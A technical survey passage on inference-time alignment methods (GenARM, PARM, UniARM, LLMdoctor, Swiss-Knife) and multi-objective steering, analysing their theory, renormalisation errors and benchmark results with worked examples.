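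This works only if training determines the scores of all complete responses, but a dataset of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of them. The sum in the proof includes every possible response, and almost all of them are gibberish. If every response had 100 tokens and a reward between −10 and 10, the g in the proof would give the tokens of even the best response a geometric mean probability within about 22% of the uniform probability. A trained g is far from uniform, because it starts from a language model and is trained mostly on fluent text. The theorem shows that a suitable g exists for every reward, but training may produce a different one.

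### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

A larger gap lies between the theorem and the sampler. Theorem 3 concerns the product of p and g over whole responses, whereas GenARM multiplies and renormalises at every token. The exact rule from the previous section shows what this leaves out. With log g as the reward, the correct next-token probability is proportional to

p(v | x, s) × g(v | x, s)^(1/β) × C(sv)

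where C(sv) is the base model's average, over ways of completing the prefix sv, of the probability that g gives to the completion, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, C(sv) is the chance that one completion drawn from each model would be identical, so it measures how well the two models agree about what comes next. GenARM's rule omits it. The omission does no harm when C is the same for every candidate token, but nothing guarantees that.

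The following example is derived from these definitions and is not an experimental result. Responses have two tokens, and β = 1. The first token is A or B, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. The second token is c or d. After A, the base model gives c and d probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give c and d probabilities of 0.5 each.

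| Response | Base probability | Reward-model probability | Product | Tilted distribution | GenARM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |
| A d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |
| B c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |
| B d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |

GenARM's rule picks A half the time, because both models give A and B equal probability at the first step. The tilted distribution picks A only 26% of the time, because every continuation of A is unlikely under one of the two models, and C is 0.18 after A but 0.5 after B. Measured by expected reward minus divergence, GenARM's rule achieves about 60% of the tilted distribution's improvement over the base model.

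The reward model gives A and B the same probability because its probability for a first token is the unweighted sum of its probabilities for the responses that begin with that token. Most of A's 0.5 comes from A d, at 0.45, which the base model rarely writes. Weighting each completion by the base model's probability of writing it gives 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, which again makes A 26% likely.

Xu and colleagues offer another interpretation of the token scores, based on others' work. If labellers choose the response with less regret, meaning less loss compared with the best available continuation, then log g(v | x, s) is the advantage of token v, which accounts for all later consequences. This supports the idea that GenARM's scores reflect what follows each token. But this advantage belongs to a problem that rewards randomness (entropy) instead of closeness to the base model, so under this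 interpretation the scores reflect continuations from a policy that isn't kept close to the base model.

The tokenwise rule could in principle reach any target distribution if g(v | x, s) were proportional to the ratio of the target's next-token probability to the base model's, raised to the power β. In the example, this corrected g gives A a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.5. But the pairwise loss would not produce it. If labellers preferred A d to B c 64% of the time, as the original g implies at β_r = 1, the corrected g would predict 39%, and training would push that prediction back toward 64%. The corrected g also depends on the base model, so using it would mean giving up a reward model that works with any base model.

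Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same discrepancy with real text in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting distributions to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy", because the bland opening "a" is plausible after either prompt, and too little on "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored the same 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The product over whole strings had a correlation of 0.958 with these scores, while the tokenwise product had a correlation of 0.090, indistinguishable from zero.

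The GPT-2 test uses two prompts instead of a reward model, and its completions are only a few words long. It shows that the error can be large, but not how large it is in GenARM. Scoring finished responses by the sum of their log probabilities avoids the problem. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses this way, using a reward computed from the base model's probabilities with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt.

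### Results against DPO and other samplers

The main experiment used the same setting as ARGS, and its base model was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Both the reward model and the DPO baseline started from this fine-tuned model and were trained for one epoch on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Each method answered 300 test prompts in at most 128 tokens, and GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

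| Method | Score against DPO | GenARM's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 69.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 69.2% |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 57.3% |
| GenARM | 51.4% | – |

Xu and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.35 points for the 51.4%. But with only 300 prompts, the choice of prompts alone produces a standard error of almost 3 points. GenARM and DPO are therefore tied, while the leads over the three other samplers are too large to be due to chance.

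It is harder to judge how much the autoregressive reward contributed to these leads. Transfer-Q was run with 20-token completions to save time, so its reward model was still scoring unfinished text. It did much better against DPO in tests by Chakraborty and colleagues on other models, which suggests that such rankings depend heavily on the implementation. The comparison also left out controlled decoding and the prefix-trained reward model of Rashid and colleagues, the closest alternatives that learn to score partial text. The table has no row for the base model at a lower temperature, so the effect of the learned preference cannot be separated from the sharpening that comes from multiplying two language models.

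### Steering a 70B model with a 7B reward model

Weak-to-strong guidance means steering a large base model with a smaller reward model. Xu and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2, a 2023 family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size comes in a version fine-tuned on example answers, which they used as the base model, and a version trained further with DPO. One 7B autoregressive reward model, trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, steered all three base models, whereas DPO had needed a separate training run for each size.

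An automatic judge compared each system's answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 with those of the unguided 7B model. GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's gain in win rate over the 70B base model. At every size, it also beat best-of-16 with an ordinary 7B reward model, even though best-of-16 generates sixteen full responses with the base model. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues had to reduce the weight to 0.4.

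The result depends somewhat on the opponent. When the systems competed with GPT-4 instead of the 7B model, GenARM's share of DPO's gain at 70B fell to just over 60% on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. On the uncorrected win rate, it was 50%. Best-of-16 now beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model on the length-controlled rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the length correction rewards, and they note that GenARM won all its direct comparisons with best-of-16. Even so, this reversal makes GenARM's lead over best-of-16 less certain than its lead over ARGS.

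The 70B models were compressed to fit the available hardware, and compression may have affected the base and DPO versions differently. AlpacaEval's answers are longer than 128 tokens, which partly makes up for the short dialogues in the main experiment. But GPT-4 judged both experiments, and neither included human evaluation.

### GenARM on newer models

Rai and colleagues tested GenARM in 2026 as a baseline for their own method. Their base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, are small models from 2024, but much more capable than LLaMA-7B. The reward models were trained on pairs of steps in mathematical solutions, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same correct beginning. The tests covered competition mathematics (MATH500), medical questions (MedXpertQA) and general instructions (AlpacaEval). The settings are equivalent to GenARM's rule at β = 1. The base models ran at a temperature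 of 0.5, so sharpening alone cannot explain the differences.

| System | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| Its 8B reward model alone | 47.2 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| GenARM | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B alone | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| Its 0.5B reward model alone | 24.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| GenARM | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
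| TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

GenARM raised Llama's mathematics score by 17 points but lowered its score on general instructions by more than a third. With Qwen, GenARM did worse than the unguided model on all three tests, though the small drops in mathematics and medicine could be due to chance, unlike the drop on general instructions. Rai and colleagues suspect that GenARM fails when the reward model is much weaker than the base model. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Tulu reward model was ten times smaller than the 70B model it improved, while Qwen's was only six times smaller than its base model. But the Tulu reward model was trained on general preferences and tested on general instructions. The mathematical reward models generate poor answers to general instructions, and GenARM's rule gives their token probabilities the same weight there as in mathematics.

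TARo addresses this with a small network, the router, that takes both models' outputs as input and sets the weight of the reward model separately for each token. On mathematics problems, the weight was high for words that organise a solution, such as "Step" and "cases", and low for words from the problem's story, such as "students". The router improved on GenARM in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but Qwen with the router still did worse than unguided Qwen on medicine and general instructions.

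### LLMdoctor: assigning credit to individual tokens

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how GenARM's reward model learns. The model's loss depends only on the total score for each response, so training can raise a preferred response's total by raising the scores of neutral words such as "and" or "the". The criticism is plausible for a limited dataset, though with enough data such errors should average out. LLMdoctor instead gives each token a reward before training the steering model.

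To find the tokens that matter, the base model computes the log probability of each token in the preference data under two prompts, one requesting helpful and thorough answers and one describing a lazy assistant that loses points for being useful. A token's importance is the absolute difference between its two log probabilities, divided by the average difference in that response and compressed to a value between 0 and 1. Tokens below a threshold get no reward. The others get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative reward in rejected ones.

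Two details weaken the claim that the method assigns credit precisely. Under the published formula and settings, a token passes the threshold once its difference reaches about 27% of the response's average, and a token with an average difference scores 0.96 out of 1. Many tokens therefore score close to 0 or 1. Taking the absolute value also removes the difference's sign, so a phrase typical of the lazy assistant earns a positive reward whenever it appears in a preferred response.

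The steering model then trains on these rewards with a method based on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Each prefix s has a flow F(s), the product of a score computed from its token rewards and a learned value. For any two positions m < n in a response, training tries to satisfy

log g(tokens m + 1 to n | x, s_m) = log F(s_n) − log F(s_m)

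where s_m and s_n are the prefixes that end at the two positions. The loss adds up the squared errors over all pairs of positions, which for a response of 128 tokens means 8,256 segments. Shen and colleagues present this as a much richer signal than one comparison per pair of responses. However, if the equation holds for every single token, it follows for every longer segment by addition. The longer segments add no new requirements, though they do penalise small errors that accumulate in the same direction. A further loss term makes the learned value higher after better-rewarded tokens.

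To generate each token, LLMdoctor multiplies the base model's probabilities by the steering model's probabilities raised to the power 0.8 (β = 1.25). GenARM combines its models in the same way, so LLMdoctor has the same renormalisation error.

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with the same LLaMA-7B base and GPT-4o as the judge, LLMdoctor scored 62.1% against GenARM and 61.0% against DPO, counting ties as half. In Shen and colleagues' rerun, GenARM scored 52.3% against DPO, close to its original result. LLMdoctor's score against DPO fell to 53.2% without the loss over segments, and to 52.8% when it learned the differences between the two prompted variants by simple regression. Both scores are about level with GenARM's, so the token rewards helped only in combination with the flow-based training.

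The size of the gain is also uncertain because the analysis supporting the exponent of 0.8 used the HH-RLHF test set, while GenARM ran at its published setting. Shen and colleagues also report that LLMdoctor produces more varied text than GenARM, but they give its diversity as 0.47 in one analysis and 0.88 in another with the same settings. In the Tulu 2 test at 70B, LLMdoctor's length-controlled win rate was 82.5%, against 82.0% for DPO, a difference well within chance for 805 prompts.

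Shen and colleagues also claim that in methods like GenARM, the small reward model's abilities cap the large model's performance. Their proof lets the exponent on g grow without limit, so the sampler always picks the token with the highest g. The same would happen with LLMdoctor, which uses the same product. At the moderate exponents people use, the base model still contributes, and the results of Rai and colleagues contradict the claim. With Qwen, GenARM solved 56.4% of the mathematics problems while steered by a reward model that solved only 24.2% on its own.

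## Steering by several preferences at once: PARM

People usually want several things from an answer, and these can conflict. The most thorough answer to a dangerous question, for example, is also the most harmful one. Multi-objective alignment gives each objective its own reward, r₁ to r_k, and lets someone choose the balance between them when the model is used. The choice takes the form of a preference vector α = (α₁, …, α_k), whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. With helpfulness first and harmlessness second, (0.8, 0.2) gives helpfulness four times the weight. The usual target is the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the rewards:

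p_β(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp((α₁r₁(x, y) + … + α_k r_k(x, y)) / β)

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it, and the scores of all such outcomes form the Pareto front. On the front, improving one objective always worsens at least one other. A good method should be able to reach every part of the front and produce outcomes in the part that the preference vector specifies.

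Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that anything that maximises a weighted sum of objectives is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive. If a weight is zero, it may be possible to improve that objective without worsening the others. However, some Pareto-optimal answers do not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but with weights that sum to 1, the third always scores 0.4 and one of the others always scores at least 0.5. Choosing between the first two at random with equal probability gives a better average than the third, 0.5 on both objectives, but someone who asks only once still gets one of the two extremes.

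### One reward model per objective

GenARM extends to several objectives by training a separate autoregressive reward model g_i for each one (the previous section describes these models). The sampler multiplies them all into the base model's probabilities:

π(v | x, s) ∝ p(v | x, s) × g₁(v | x, s)^(α₁/β) × … × g_k(v | x, s)^(α_k/β)

Changing the balance requires changing only the exponents. Xu and colleagues tested the rule on Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Both reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which labels each pair of answers separately for the two objectives. GPT-4 compared the steered answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two objectives than rewarded soups, and about the same trade-offs as reinforcement learning that retrained the model for every balance.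 The 7B reward models could also steer Alpaca-65B.

The two standard baselines in this area, rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding (MOD), both fine-tune one copy of the language model per objective. Rewarded soups averages the copies' weights in the proportions given by α, while MOD runs all the copies and combines their next-token logits in those proportions. If each copy had reached the tilted distribution for its own reward, raising each copy's whole-response probability to the power of its proportion, multiplying the results and normalizing would give exactly the target above. Both baselines require training the language model itself, which GenARM avoids.

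*PARM* identifies two faults in GenARM's approach. The first is that every additional objective requires more computation, because it adds a reward model that has to run at every token. The second is that the reward models are trained separately, so their scores may conflict when the sampler adds them. This second fault arises because real reward models are inaccurate, and separate training never tests how well their sum predicts anything. If every log g_i were an accurate reward, their weighted sum would be exactly the reward in the target, and training them together would add nothing.

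### One adapter for every preference vector

PARM (preference-aware autoregressive reward model) uses a single reward model whose weights depend on α. The model may have billions of weights, while α has only two or three entries. PARM links the two through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources. LoRA freezes a weight matrix θ₀ with m rows and n columns and adds a product BA, where B is an m × r matrix and A is r × n. Training adjusts only B and A, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, it adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

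PARM inserts a small r × r matrix W(α) between the two, with a constant c that sets the scale:

θ(α) = θ₀ + c × B W(α) A

Let b₁, …, b_r be the columns of B and a₁, …, a_r the rows of A. Multiplying a column by a row gives an m × n matrix. The two products are sums of such matrices:

BA = Σ b_i a_i, summing over i

B W A = Σ w_ij b_i a_j, summing over i and j

LoRA pairs each column only with the row of the same number, which gives r terms. The second form, called bilinear, pairs every column with every row, which gives r² terms, each with its own coefficient. For r = 8, the bilinear form has 64 terms, while LoRA has 8.

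*PARM* proves that these r² matrices are linearly independent if B and A both have rank r. Suppose that some combination Σ c_ij b_i a_j equals zero. Grouping the terms by column gives Σ b_i (Σ c_ij a_j) = 0. The columns b_i are linearly independent, so every sum in parentheses must be zero. The rows a_j are also linearly independent, so every c_ij must be zero.

*PARM* concludes that the bilinear form is more expressive than LoRA, but this is true only while B and A stay fixed. BW is an m × r matrix, so ordinary LoRA could have learned the same update for any single preference vector. The advantage of the bilinear form is that many preference vectors can share one B and one A, which contain nearly all the trainable parameters.

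The full design divides the update into a part that all vectors share and a part that depends on the vector:

θ(α) = θ₀ + c × (B₁ W₁ A₁ + B₂ W₂(α) A₂)

The shared part is meant to capture what the objectives have in common, such as fluency. In the experiments, both parts have rank 4. A linear layer computes W₂(α) as α₁M₁ + … + α_kM_k, where each M_i is a learned 4 × 4 matrix. Each additional objective therefore adds only 16 parameters for each weight matrix that PARM adapts.

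Because the entries of α sum to one, θ(α) is the average, weighted by α, of the k sets of parameters that PARM uses when a single objective has all the weight. PARM is in this sense a rewarded soup of reward models. Unlike rewarded soups, which trains its specialists separately and averages them afterwards, PARM also trains the averages.

### Training on random preference vectors

Each training step draws a random α and computes θ(α). It then takes a batch of comparisons for each objective, computes GenARM's loss on each batch, and adds the losses with α as the weights:

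loss = α₁ × loss₁(g_α) + … + α_k × loss_k(g_α)

Here g_α is the reward model with weights θ(α). The step ends with a gradient update of the adapter, while θ₀ stays frozen. To generate text, the sampler uses GenARM's rule for a single reward model, with g_α in place of g, so it has the same renormalisation error as GenARM.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, PARM's weighted loss leads it to average preference probabilities, whereas GenARM averages scores, which are log-odds. For a given pair of responses, let P_i be the probability that labellers judging objective i prefer the first. The loss is smallest when the reward model predicts that the first is preferred with probability α₁P₁ + … + α_kP_k.

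The difference matters when one preference is much stronger than the other. Suppose 90% of labellers find an answer more helpful than a refusal, and 90% find it more harmful. Both methods rank the answer and the refusal equally when helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight. If 99.9% find the answer more harmful, GenARM prefers the refusal until the weight on helpfulness passes 0.76. PARM switches to the answer at 0.56, and would do so at about the same weight even if every labeller found the answer more harmful.

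The distribution of preference vectors used in training may also matter. Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B to follow a preference vector written into the prompt, and compared three fixed distributions. Drawing mostly balanced vectors worked best for trading off harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting the distribution towards the vectors on which the model currently performs worst, and it matched or beat all three on both pairs. PARM's training loop also draws vectors from a fixed distribution, but these results are only indirect evidence about PARM because the experiments trained the language model itself.

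### Hypervolume and mean inner product

*PARM* compares methods on two measures, hypervolume and mean inner product. Both are computed from answers generated for a range of preference vectors, with the scores averaged for each vector to give one point per vector. Hypervolume is the size of the region that these points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. Mean inner product multiplies each point's scores by the weights in its vector, adds the products, and averages the sums over the vectors.

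The table shows two invented systems, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Preference vector | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |

Measured from (0, 0), the middle point dominates a square of area 9, and each of the other points adds an area of 1, so both systems have a hypervolume of 11. But System 2 does the opposite of what its user asks, so its mean inner product is (1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1.67, compared with (4 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3.67 for System 1. Hypervolume measures how good the available trade-offs are, while mean inner product also reflects whether the vector selects the right one.

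Rewards have no meaningful zero, and hypervolume also depends on the chosen reference point. Percentage improvements in mean inner product or hypervolume therefore mean little, including the 224% that *PARM* reports for mean inner product.

### Results, and two attempts to repeat them

The main test used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K with 11 evenly spaced vectors. Two public reward models, one for each objective, scored the answers. All the trained models started from Alpaca-7B. MOD used small fine-tuned models to steer the 65B base model, because fine-tuning two 65B models would have taken too much compute.

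| Method | Hypervolume, 7B base | Mean inner product, 7B base | Hypervolume, 65B base | Mean inner product, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

PARM leads on both measures. GenARM comes second on hypervolume but last on mean inner product, so it produced good trade-offs but matched them poorly to the preference vectors. Part of the reason may be that *PARM*'s comparison capped the exponents on both the helpfulness and harmlessness models at 1. In their own test of GenARM, Xu and colleagues kept the same cap for helpfulness but let the harmlessness exponent rise to 5. PARM also trained for two epochs, while GenARM's reward models trained for one.

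Other groups have rerun the comparison with the same base models and dataset, but with answers of at most 512 tokens instead of 1,024. *UniARM* found that PARM still led GenARM on the 7B model, with a hypervolume of 109.0 against 97.7, but GenARM's mean inner product more than doubled to 1.78, compared with 2.75 for PARM, which roughly halves the gap. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, found the opposite order. On the 7B model, PARM's hypervolume was 102.6, below GenARM's 110.7 and MOD's 114.1, and the three mean inner products were almost equal. On the 65B model, GenARM led PARM by 262.2 to 222.0. The tests differ in several ways, as Chen and colleagues trained their own versions of the reward models and always chose the most likely token, but the advantage of joint training evidently depends on the setup.

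Chen and colleagues also object to collapsing several objectives into one weighted sum. Their method, CAGE, treats the objectives as players in a game. Each player chooses how much of its weighted reward to apply to each candidate token, given what the others apply, and the sampler uses the equilibrium. CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261.3 in the 7B test. But their Theorem 3 shows that the equilibrium still maximises the weighted sum of rewards, minus a divergence penalty and an extra penalty for sharply lowering any candidate's probability. CAGE weighted the divergence penalty by 0.2, while GenARM used β = 1, so some of CAGE's lead may come from stronger steering.

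PARM's second task added humour as a third objective. A 1.1-billion-parameter reward model steered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on HH-RLHF dialogues, with 36 preference vectors. PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, against 44.4 for GenARM and 42.9 for MOD, and its mean inner product was 1.42, against 0.93 and 0.92. All three methods trained for one epoch here, so extra training cannot explain the lead. PARM had 1.53 million trainable parameters, and the other two had 4.59 million each. It also generated text faster, which a later section covers.

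An ablation on the 7B safety task suggests which parts matter. It compares three versions that each train one reward model on random vectors and have about the same number of parameters.

| Version | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Only matching columns and rows paired (SVD-LoRA) | 101.8 | 1.62 |
| Full W(α), no shared part | 104.4 | 2.38 |
| Full W(α) with a shared part (PARM) | 113.4 | 2.59 |

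Even the simplest version has twice GenARM's mean inner product in the same test, which suggests that joint training accounts for much of the improvement. The full matrix mainly improves how well the answers follow the vector, and the shared part mainly improves the trade-offs.

### A request for help with insurance fraud

*PARM* shows how the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changes the answer to a user who wants to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer lists methods, including exaggerated claims and a fake identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it tells the user not to break the law and suggests looking for legal ways to save on insurance. With equal weights, it offers steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, starting with making sure that all claims are accurate, and recommends legal advice for anyone unsure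 about an aspect of insurance fraud.

The answer accepts the user's goal, gives advice that would not help achieve it, and never says that fraud is wrong. *PARM* presents this as a successful balance between the objectives, but it is better described as evasive and partly complicit. In a second example, about embarrassing someone in public, the harm decreases slowly as the weight on harmlessness rises. At a weight of 0.4, the model still recommends posting about the victim on social media without their knowledge. At 0.7, it advises against embarrassing people but lists ways to do it anyway.

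A compromise can work when a useful and harmless answer exists. Xu and colleagues asked GenARM how to post tweets that look as if they came from the president. With equal coefficients, it warned against impersonation and suggested quoting the official account or using a parody account. The model gave no such answer to the fraud request, and there may not be one.

More weight on harmlessness is not a general solution either, because one preference vector has to serve all requests, and a weight high enough to stop help with fraud may also block a lawful question. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. At equal weights, it added a reminder about licences and local laws, which is arguably the best answer. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

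The underlying problem is that a weighted sum lets a gain in one preference offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. If helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, one extra point of helpfulness offsets one point of harm, and a sufficiently helpful answer can offset any amount. Such trade-offs are reasonable for humour or length, but safety rules usually set a level of harm that an answer must not exceed, however useful it is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets the weight on safety to meet such a limit, as a later section explains.

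It also matters who sets the vector. Work on multi-objective alignment generally describes it as the user's preference. This is clearly right for humour, because the user reads the jokes. But insurance fraud harms the insurer and its other customers, and a humiliating post harms its victim, so a user who sets the harmlessness weight to zero is deciding for the people harmed. A company that offers such a model could let users control style and set the safety weight itself, but it would have to choose that weight knowing that its effect also depends on the reward models.

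### UniARM: adjusting shared features

*UniARM* (February 2026) keeps PARM's single reward model but changes how α enters it. The paper argues that PARM does not cleanly separate the part shared across objectives from the part that depends on α. The shared part may miss some of what the objectives have in common, and the part that depends on α may mix up features that belong to different objectives. *UniARM* calls this feature entanglement.

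UniARM therefore extracts only one set of features and lets the preference vector adjust them. It first turns a short description of each objective into a vector, using the reward model's own embedding layer, and averages these vectors with α as the weights. From the average o, a small low-rank network computes a scale γ(o) and a shift η(o) for every feature. If h is the vector of shared features that an adapted layer produces, the layer's new output is

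h′ = (1 + γ(o)) × h + η(o), feature by feature

PARM adds different features for different vectors, whereas UniARM makes the same features stronger or weaker. UniARM's scale and shift can be merged into the model's weights before generation, so it runs as fast as PARM. It also has almost exactly the same number of parameters.

The second change is an additional loss that trains the reward model on overall labels as well as the separate labels for each objective. For each α, *UniARM* adds up each response's weighted scores and labels the response with the higher total as better. The totals reflect how strongly each objective favours a response, which PARM's averaging of probabilities mostly ignores. A severe safety problem can therefore decide the overall label even when harmlessness has less than half the weight.

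| Base model and objectives | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B, two objectives | 111.7 / 1.99 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 131.8 / 3.76 |
| Tulu 2 13B, three objectives | 97.4 / 1.07 | 119.2 / 1.21 | 125.6 / 1.34 |

Each cell gives hypervolume and then mean inner product. UniARM scores higher on both measures in every row, though its lead over PARM is much smaller in the second and third rows. Without the additional loss, it still scored 123.5 and 3.23 on the 7B model, so most of the gain there comes from the new architecture. With the shared adapter also removed, leaving only the scaling and shifting, it scored 99.5 and 2.20, below PARM. These results show that the combination works better, but they don't show that entanglement limited PARM's performance.

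*UniARM* uses public reward models both to label its training data and to produce the final scores. A method can therefore do well by fitting the quirks of those models. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the answers of several methods with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO still scored higher than the others, but the score of one older method, which had done well under the original reward models, fell sharply.

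### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A preference vector of (0.5, 0.5) gives two objectives equal influence only if their scores are on comparable scales, and training separate reward models does not ensure this. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that, when a sampler chooses among a set of candidates, an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates.

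They measured the effect with three scorers, each a LoRA adapter trained with DPO on a 7B model from the Qwen2.5 family (2024). A 3B model proposed seven candidates for the next step of the answer, and the adapters scored them for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The typical standard deviations of the scores were 0.0050, 0.0035 and 0.0008, respectively. With equal weights, harmlessness therefore accounted for about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

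Swiss-Knife corrects this by standardising each objective's scores across the seven candidates, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then compares candidates in pairs, accounting for the uncertainty in each score, and picks the next step at random, favouring the winners. Another language model judged the answers to 60 prompts under seven preference vectors, on scales from 0 to 1. Switching off the standardisation lowered honesty by 0.25 and quality by 0.20 but left safety almost unchanged, as expected from the measured influence. The test also switched off a second standardisation, which balances the adapters' scores against the results of the pairwise comparisons, so the unequal scales may not account for the whole drop.

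In the main comparison, with 120 prompts, Swiss-Knife scored 0.797 on a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty. The unguided base model scored 0.750, higher than best-of-N, rewarded soups, ARGS or MOD. MOD had the highest safety score, but it refused two-thirds of the prompts.

Swiss-Knife produced better answers overall, but the preference vector had little effect on them. The correlation between an objective's weight and its score was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with seven vectors. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 that two mixed vectors achieved. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can change behaviour only within a small range.

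GenARM can have the same problem of scale, because it adds the scores of separately trained models. Xu and colleagues may have chosen unequal ranges for their two exponents to correct for this manually. PARM is less prone to the problem, because its loss averages preference probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

Standardising has a drawback for safety. Among seven candidates, no score can lie more than about 2.45 standard deviations from the average, so a catastrophic candidate is penalised little more than the worst candidate in a harmless set. If all seven are harmless, standardising also magnifies trivial differences between them. Karmakar and colleagues observe that their sampler sometimes continues with mildly harmful text when it should have declined, and suggest removing candidates above a harmfulness threshold before the final draw.

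## Weighting sampled responses, whole and partial

The reward of a finished response gives its exact multiplier, exp(r/β), so no prefix value is needed. Weighting whole responses therefore avoids the renormalisation error of tokenwise methods such as GenARM. The standard method is importance sampling, which draws samples from an easy-to-sample distribution and weights them to represent a different one.

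### Importance weights

Suppose one wants the average of some quantity f(y) under the tilted distribution but can draw only from the base model. Multiplying and dividing by the base model's probability gives

E_pβ[f(y)] = E_p[f(y) × p_β(y | x) / p(y | x)] = E_p[f(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] / Z(x)

The ratio p_β/p is the importance weight. Z(x) is unknown, but it is also an average under the base model, the average of exp(r/β), so the same N draws can estimate it. Dividing one estimate by the other gives self-normalised weights, which sum to one:

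w_i = exp(r_i/β) / (exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_N/β))

The estimate of the average is then w₁f(y₁) + … + w_N f(y_N). It needs only the responses and their rewards, not the base model's probabilities.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, 1 / (w₁² + … + w_N²), which is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. The table shows ten responses with rewards from 0 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5.

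| β | Weight of the best response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 9.3 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 1.2 |

A sample can have a high effective size and still be poor, because the formula covers only the responses that were drawn. In the opening three-response example at β = 0.5, ten draws usually miss response C, which has more than half of the target probability. A sample of seven As and three Bs has an effective size of 5.0 even though it contains no C. In a very large sample, where C appears at its expected rate, the effective size is only 1.7 per ten draws.

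### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

KL(p_β ‖ p) is the average of log(p_β/p) over responses from the tilted distribution p_β. A typical response from p_β is therefore about exp(KL) times as probable under p_β as under the base model p. Together, such responses have nearly all the probability under p_β but only about exp(−KL) under the base model, so one is likely to appear only after roughly exp(KL) draws from the base model.

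If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²).

| β | KL divergence | Chance that a draw reaches the tilted average | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 16% | 2.7 |
| σ/2 | 2 | 2.3% | 55 |
| σ/4 | 8 | 0.003% | 8.9 million |

The last column grows as exp(2 × KL), faster than the time to a first success, because an accurate average requires many good responses, not just one.

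### Keeping the best, resampling, or running a chain

Instead of keeping the best of N scored responses, a sampler can pick one at random with probabilities w_i. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the two methods give similar results with four samples, and both fall well short of the target:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
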